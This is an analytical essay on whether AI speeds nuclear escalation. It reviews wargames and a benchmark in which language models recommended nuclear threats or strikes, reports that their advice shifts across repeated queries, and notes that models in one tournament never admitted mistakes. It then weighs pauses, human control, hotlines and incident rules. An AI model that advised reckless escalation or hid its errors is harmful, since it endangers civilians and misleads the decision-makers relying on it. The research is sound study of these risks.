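*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only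 a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the free choice of aims or of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the training text to explain why models escalate. Writers on nuclear strategy, Kahn and Schelling among them, have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their franker private discussions rarely become public. A model trained on this material would have many examples of escalation to draw on and few of backing down.

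The two explanations are compatible, but if the rules matter most, the same model might give cautious advice to a ministry that asks how to end a crisis and reckless advice to one that asks how to win it.

Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That seems right, and it limits what Payne's results can add to the older debate between Kahn and Brodie. But the behaviour of models still matters if leaders are going to take advice from them.

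### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave up the back-and-forth of a game to collect many more answers. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on them. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state. It could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

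The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

This is much lower than Payne's 95 per cent, partly because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 moves between the two sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, almost half the games would include one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in rules and scenarios, and from the way a crisis can get worse during a game.

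The benchmark shows how unstable the advice can be, although it cannot measure jumps directly because a single question has no previous rung. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, and on 11 per cent they included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. A staff officer who asked the same question twice in five minutes might see the advice go from restraint to a nuclear threat with no change in the crisis, and one who asked only once would not know that the other answer had been possible.

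Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of pressure by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2 became more aggressive under pressure in both studies, but much less so in this one.

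The country the models advised mattered more. Across all the models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because nuclear states have different doctrines.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a related case, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. But that game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether people would have stopped at the nuclear threshold where models did not.

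### Games with human players

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes two games from 2023 in which people made all the decisions. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The players did not know that the rival's moves were scripted. The rival first put pressure on the ally, then hit two of the ally's bases with missiles. Finally, it threatened to use nuclear weapons and launched a wide conventional attack whose targets included the players' own early-warning radars and bomber bases.

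CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups that differed only in what they were told about the rival's AI. One group had an intelligence estimate of how far the rival relied on AI, and the other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. The groups did not differ significantly in their first responses to the crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

The two groups did differ after the large conventional attack. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out. Those who did not know chose a stronger conventional response, which they described as escalating in order to de-escalate. Uncertainty about the rival's AI therefore seems to have led players to respond more forcefully, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold.

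CSIS concludes that its results count against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design does not support so broad a conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. With only 29 players, the study could also have missed a real difference in nuclear risk. The players' discussions are more informative. Some wanted to attack the part of the rival's network that supported its decisions, to slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond. Others worried that cutting communications would leave the rival's software working from old information and giving worse advice.

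The RAND Corporation had already tried to include machine speed in a game. According to RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the players controlled forces that mixed crewed and autonomous systems. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes a setting in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had AI. The fighting spread until people died, and the first deaths made the game far more tense. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might just destroy each other without anyone much caring.

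The players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, a form of the risk-taking that Kahn and Schelling described. In RAND's account, the speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage.

RAND's result is the most direct support any of these games gives to the idea of a flash war, but it comes from one exploratory game, and RAND did not run the same scenario with slower machines for comparison. The weapons were also imaginary, so the designers had to decide how they would behave, and the outcome presumably depended partly on what the designers already believed about autonomous systems.

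### Turns and seconds

In a turn-based game like those in Payne's tournament, researchers can see when a player skips ten rungs in one move. They cannot measure how fast the crisis escalates, because the next turn does not begin until both sides have finished. Payne's shortest games lasted only a few turns, but a turn might stand for an hour or a week. None of these studies tested the effect of speed, which would require running the same crisis with the same options and varying only how long the players had to answer.

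The models in Payne's tournament and in the benchmark also differ from software that armed forces are likely to use. Payne's models played heads of state with full authority over nuclear weapons, which no government proposes to give a model. A military decision-support system would have its own instructions and data, and its users could reject its advice. The software that controls a ship's guns may not be a language model. Newer versions have replaced all three of Payne's models, so his percentages matter less than the finding that a model can be restrained in one setting and extremely aggressive in another.

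### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence from real fighting. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that American forces were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data, and that the tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. He also said that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot and when. His statement indicates where the tools saved time, but because he was describing his own operation, it is not independent evidence of how carefully people checked the targets.

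The largest step in the war was the opening attack. President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ordered it after weeks of American military build-up, during talks about Iran's nuclear programme, so they had plenty of time to deliberate. Iran then fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases. This widened the war within a day, but Iranian leaders had already threatened such a response, and the speed of missiles is enough to explain the pace.

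This evidence does not show that automation caused either step. The AI that Cooper described speeds up the work between a decision to fight and the strikes that follow, but it could still affect the size of a step indirectly. The time it takes to find targets restrains escalation, as mobilization does in Kahn's account, though to a lesser degree. A military that can prepare many more targets in a day can offer its leaders a larger opening attack. However, the war did not involve two highly automated forces reacting to each other, and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

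## Keeping time to decide, and stopping after a sudden jump

Most proposals for slowing a machine-speed crisis address one kind of failure and do little about the others. A rule that keeps two fleets' software from firing would not restrain a president who had decided on a disarming strike. A hotline is no help in an exchange that ends before anyone can pick up the telephone. The proposals also raise the same practical doubts. A rival may be unable to verify a government's compliance, a government may refuse to react more slowly than its rival, and a person with seconds to decide may have little control.

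### Limits and pauses for automated weapons

The simplest way to slow rapid escalation is to limit what weapons may do without approval. A navy could let a ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles on their own but require an officer's order before the ship fires at the launcher. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, an autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator before continuing.

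Similar limits could apply to cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists proposals to treat nuclear systems as a red line and to require human control of any consequential cyberattack. These would help reduce the danger Johnson described, in which an automated attack on a command network makes a country fear for its nuclear weapons. But an attacker may not know which networks also serve nuclear forces, and the defender has good reasons not to publish a list of them.

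An automatic pause, like the five-second halt in futures trading in 2010, stops the systems after a set amount of fighting. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 exchanges in ten minutes carried a 63 per cent risk of a major attack. If both sides' software stopped for five minutes after every 50 exchanges, only 100 exchanges would fit into the ten minutes, and the risk would fall to just under 10 per cent. If commanders used the first pause to end the fighting, the risk would be about 5 per cent.

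If only one side pauses, however, the other has time for 500 attacks before the paused side responds. No navy would accept that, though one might accept a pause that still allowed its ships to intercept missiles. But defence and attack are hard to separate when the best defence is to jam or destroy the launcher.

Current American policy suggests little interest in slower weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months before. The command could set strict limits as easily as loose ones, but a government creating it so quickly presumably expects to gain from autonomy.

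A rival would also find a pause very hard to verify. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, let inspectors visit bases and count warheads, but a pause is a few lines of software. Even if a government let a rival's inspectors read its targeting code, which is unlikely, its engineers could remove the pause after the inspectors left. Governments may still want pauses for their own protection, since none wants its software to start a war it did not choose. That self-interest is probably a better basis for pauses than a treaty.

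Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that people who doubt any agreement could keep up with AI often overstate the problem, because what matters is how fast armed forces absorb the technology, which they do slowly. That seems right about large weapons programmes, but less so about a software update to drones already in service.

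### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima. According to the White House, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This political statement has no legal force, does not define human control and does not provide for inspections. Perry World House notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow launches by an algorithm, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

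The Lima statement's wording is also narrow, because it covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. The Biden administration's own 2022 nuclear review had gone further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. In the *PRISM* story of a war between the United States and China, both governments would have complied with the statement, since their leaders approved every attack.

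Since then the two governments' discussions have broadened from nuclear weapons to AI in general. In September 2026 Democratic lawmakers Ted Lieu and Ed Markey asked President Trump to get Xi to commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. According to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026), they said that American policy already followed this principle. China's account of Xi's visit to Washington later that month affirmed that AI must stay under human control.

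Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military use. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

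In late 2026, both governments favour human control in principle, but neither has accepted a binding rule. Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war, but it covers only "major" military action. A fast escalation could begin with one drone shooting down another, which is not major military action.

Waiting is less risky in nuclear decisions than in a naval battle if a government's missiles can survive a first strike. If Brodie was right about hidden and hardened missiles, better-protected forces might give leaders more time than any rule about AI.

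Verification is as difficult here as with pauses, because a launch system that requires a human order looks the same from outside as one that does not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One possible safeguard would require a second kind of sensor, with separate software, to confirm any warning before it was reported to a leader as an attack. This check would matter more as warning systems changed. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) says these systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

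### Petrov's few minutes

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It rated the information as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

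He had reasons for doubt that did not come from the computer. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also had several minutes to decide. With less time, or with software that merged all the evidence into one score, he might have had no evidence to weigh against the warning.

Petrov's case proves little about how reliable people are. He said later that he had never been certain. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited even if he had reported an attack. One success in one trial is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with any success rate above 5 per cent. Adding the similar false alarms that American officers recognised in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980 makes three successes in three, which raises that lower limit only to about 37 per cent.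 The sample is also biased, because a failure might have left nobody to record it.

People under pressure can also make mistakes when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, during a skirmish with Iranian boats, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A human check is most useful when the person has independent information and enough time to compare it with the machine's.

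With only seconds to decide, the officer can do little more than accept or reject the recommendation based on past experience with the system. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington made a similar complaint about targeting. The officer may still be legally responsible, but most of the control belongs to the people who decided beforehand what the system could recommend and what would happen if nobody answered.

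### Hotlines and rules for incidents

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation. The two governments set up the Hot Line, at first a teleprinter link, the following year. In June 1967, during Israel's war with Egypt, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

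A hotline is easy to verify, because either side can send a test message, and it does not slow anyone's weapons. But it helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

In September 2026, the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both agreements but does not define an incident or name who would run the channel. Lonergan considers the channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it has no enforcement or verification. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on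 AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Such a channel could stop a spiral that takes hours. If a drone sank a patrol boat by mistake, its government could say so before the other side chose a reprisal. In an exchange that lasts seconds, the channel would help only if something such as an automatic pause had already stopped the shooting. The government would also have to admit the mistake, which none of the models in Payne's tournament did.

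Rules agreed in advance could prevent some of these calls. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 barred their crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It also required them to signal dangerous manoeuvres, and naval officers from both countries met every year to go over complaints. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on it. Their agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other forces, and reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did. It might, for instance, require a drone to keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and to show that it was operating without a pilot.

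This proposal passes the practical tests better than most. Each side could check compliance with its own radar and cameras, as the two navies did after 1972, without seeing the other's code. The rules would apply mainly before any shooting, so following them would do little to slow the machines in battle. However, an opponent who knew the rules could predict how the machines would behave. If a drone always turned away at 500 metres, a rival could steer it by approaching from the right direction.

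The rules also work only if both navies want them to. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, fifteen years into the agreement. China and the United States accepted a voluntary code for encounters at sea in 2014, but four years later a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of an American one.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, aims to make malfunctions rarer. States that endorse it promise to test their systems, to train the people who use them not to trust them too much, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections. An early draft included human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text omits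 this.

### Stopping a war that has erupted

None of these measures would stop a leader who wanted a sudden war, and they would fail to prevent some accidents. In 1963, Kahn and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute considered how a war might end after an eruption, and they thought an unintended war might be the easiest to stop. If both sides could hold their forces back, and both saw that the risks of going on far outweighed any possible gain, they would only need to call the war off. To do that, they would need communications equipment that still worked, so that they could exchange messages and reassurances.

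Whether the war could be stopped depended largely on what had come before it. An accidental attack out of the blue would probably be poorly coordinated and use only the forces on routine alert. The victim might recognise the mistake, perhaps retaliate once, and stop. After a long, tense crisis, both sides would have many more weapons ready, and the first attack could be large and well organised. Once a war had begun by accident, either side might also decide to try to win it. A war over a definite political aim would be even harder to end, because the two sides would have to bargain over the aim as well as stop the fighting.

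Automation weakens the distinction between a calm start and a tense one. Software can coordinate an attack without days of preparation, so a mistake on a quiet day could set off a large, well-organised attack. That attack would look deliberate, and the victim would lose one of the best clues that it was an accident.

Kahn's group also assumed that forces would stop when their leaders told them to. But an army may design drones to keep attacking when they lose contact, because the enemy will try to jam them. If a president offers a truce while such drones are still attacking, the other side has little reason to believe the offer. Designers could make a drone's permission to attack expire unless its commander renewed it. But then an enemy could disarm the drones by jamming them, so armed forces would probably resist this.

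Damaged communications would make matters worse. The Hudson group wanted a command system that could carry offers and counteroffers during a nuclear war, and they saw that its safety would depend on what the enemy expected. An enemy would leave the system alone if they thought destroying it would set off a mass launch, but might attack it if they expected the opponent's forces to wait for orders. An automatic response could therefore protect the means of negotiating, but it could also cause a catastrophe if it was triggered by mistake. The group also worried that better control would make limited nuclear war more feasible and so remove a deterrent.

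A separate link between leaders would avoid part of this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from escalating (Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). If the system survived the first attacks, two leaders could at least agree that neither had wanted the war. They would still need working links to their own forces, because a drone that had lost contact would not receive the order to stop.
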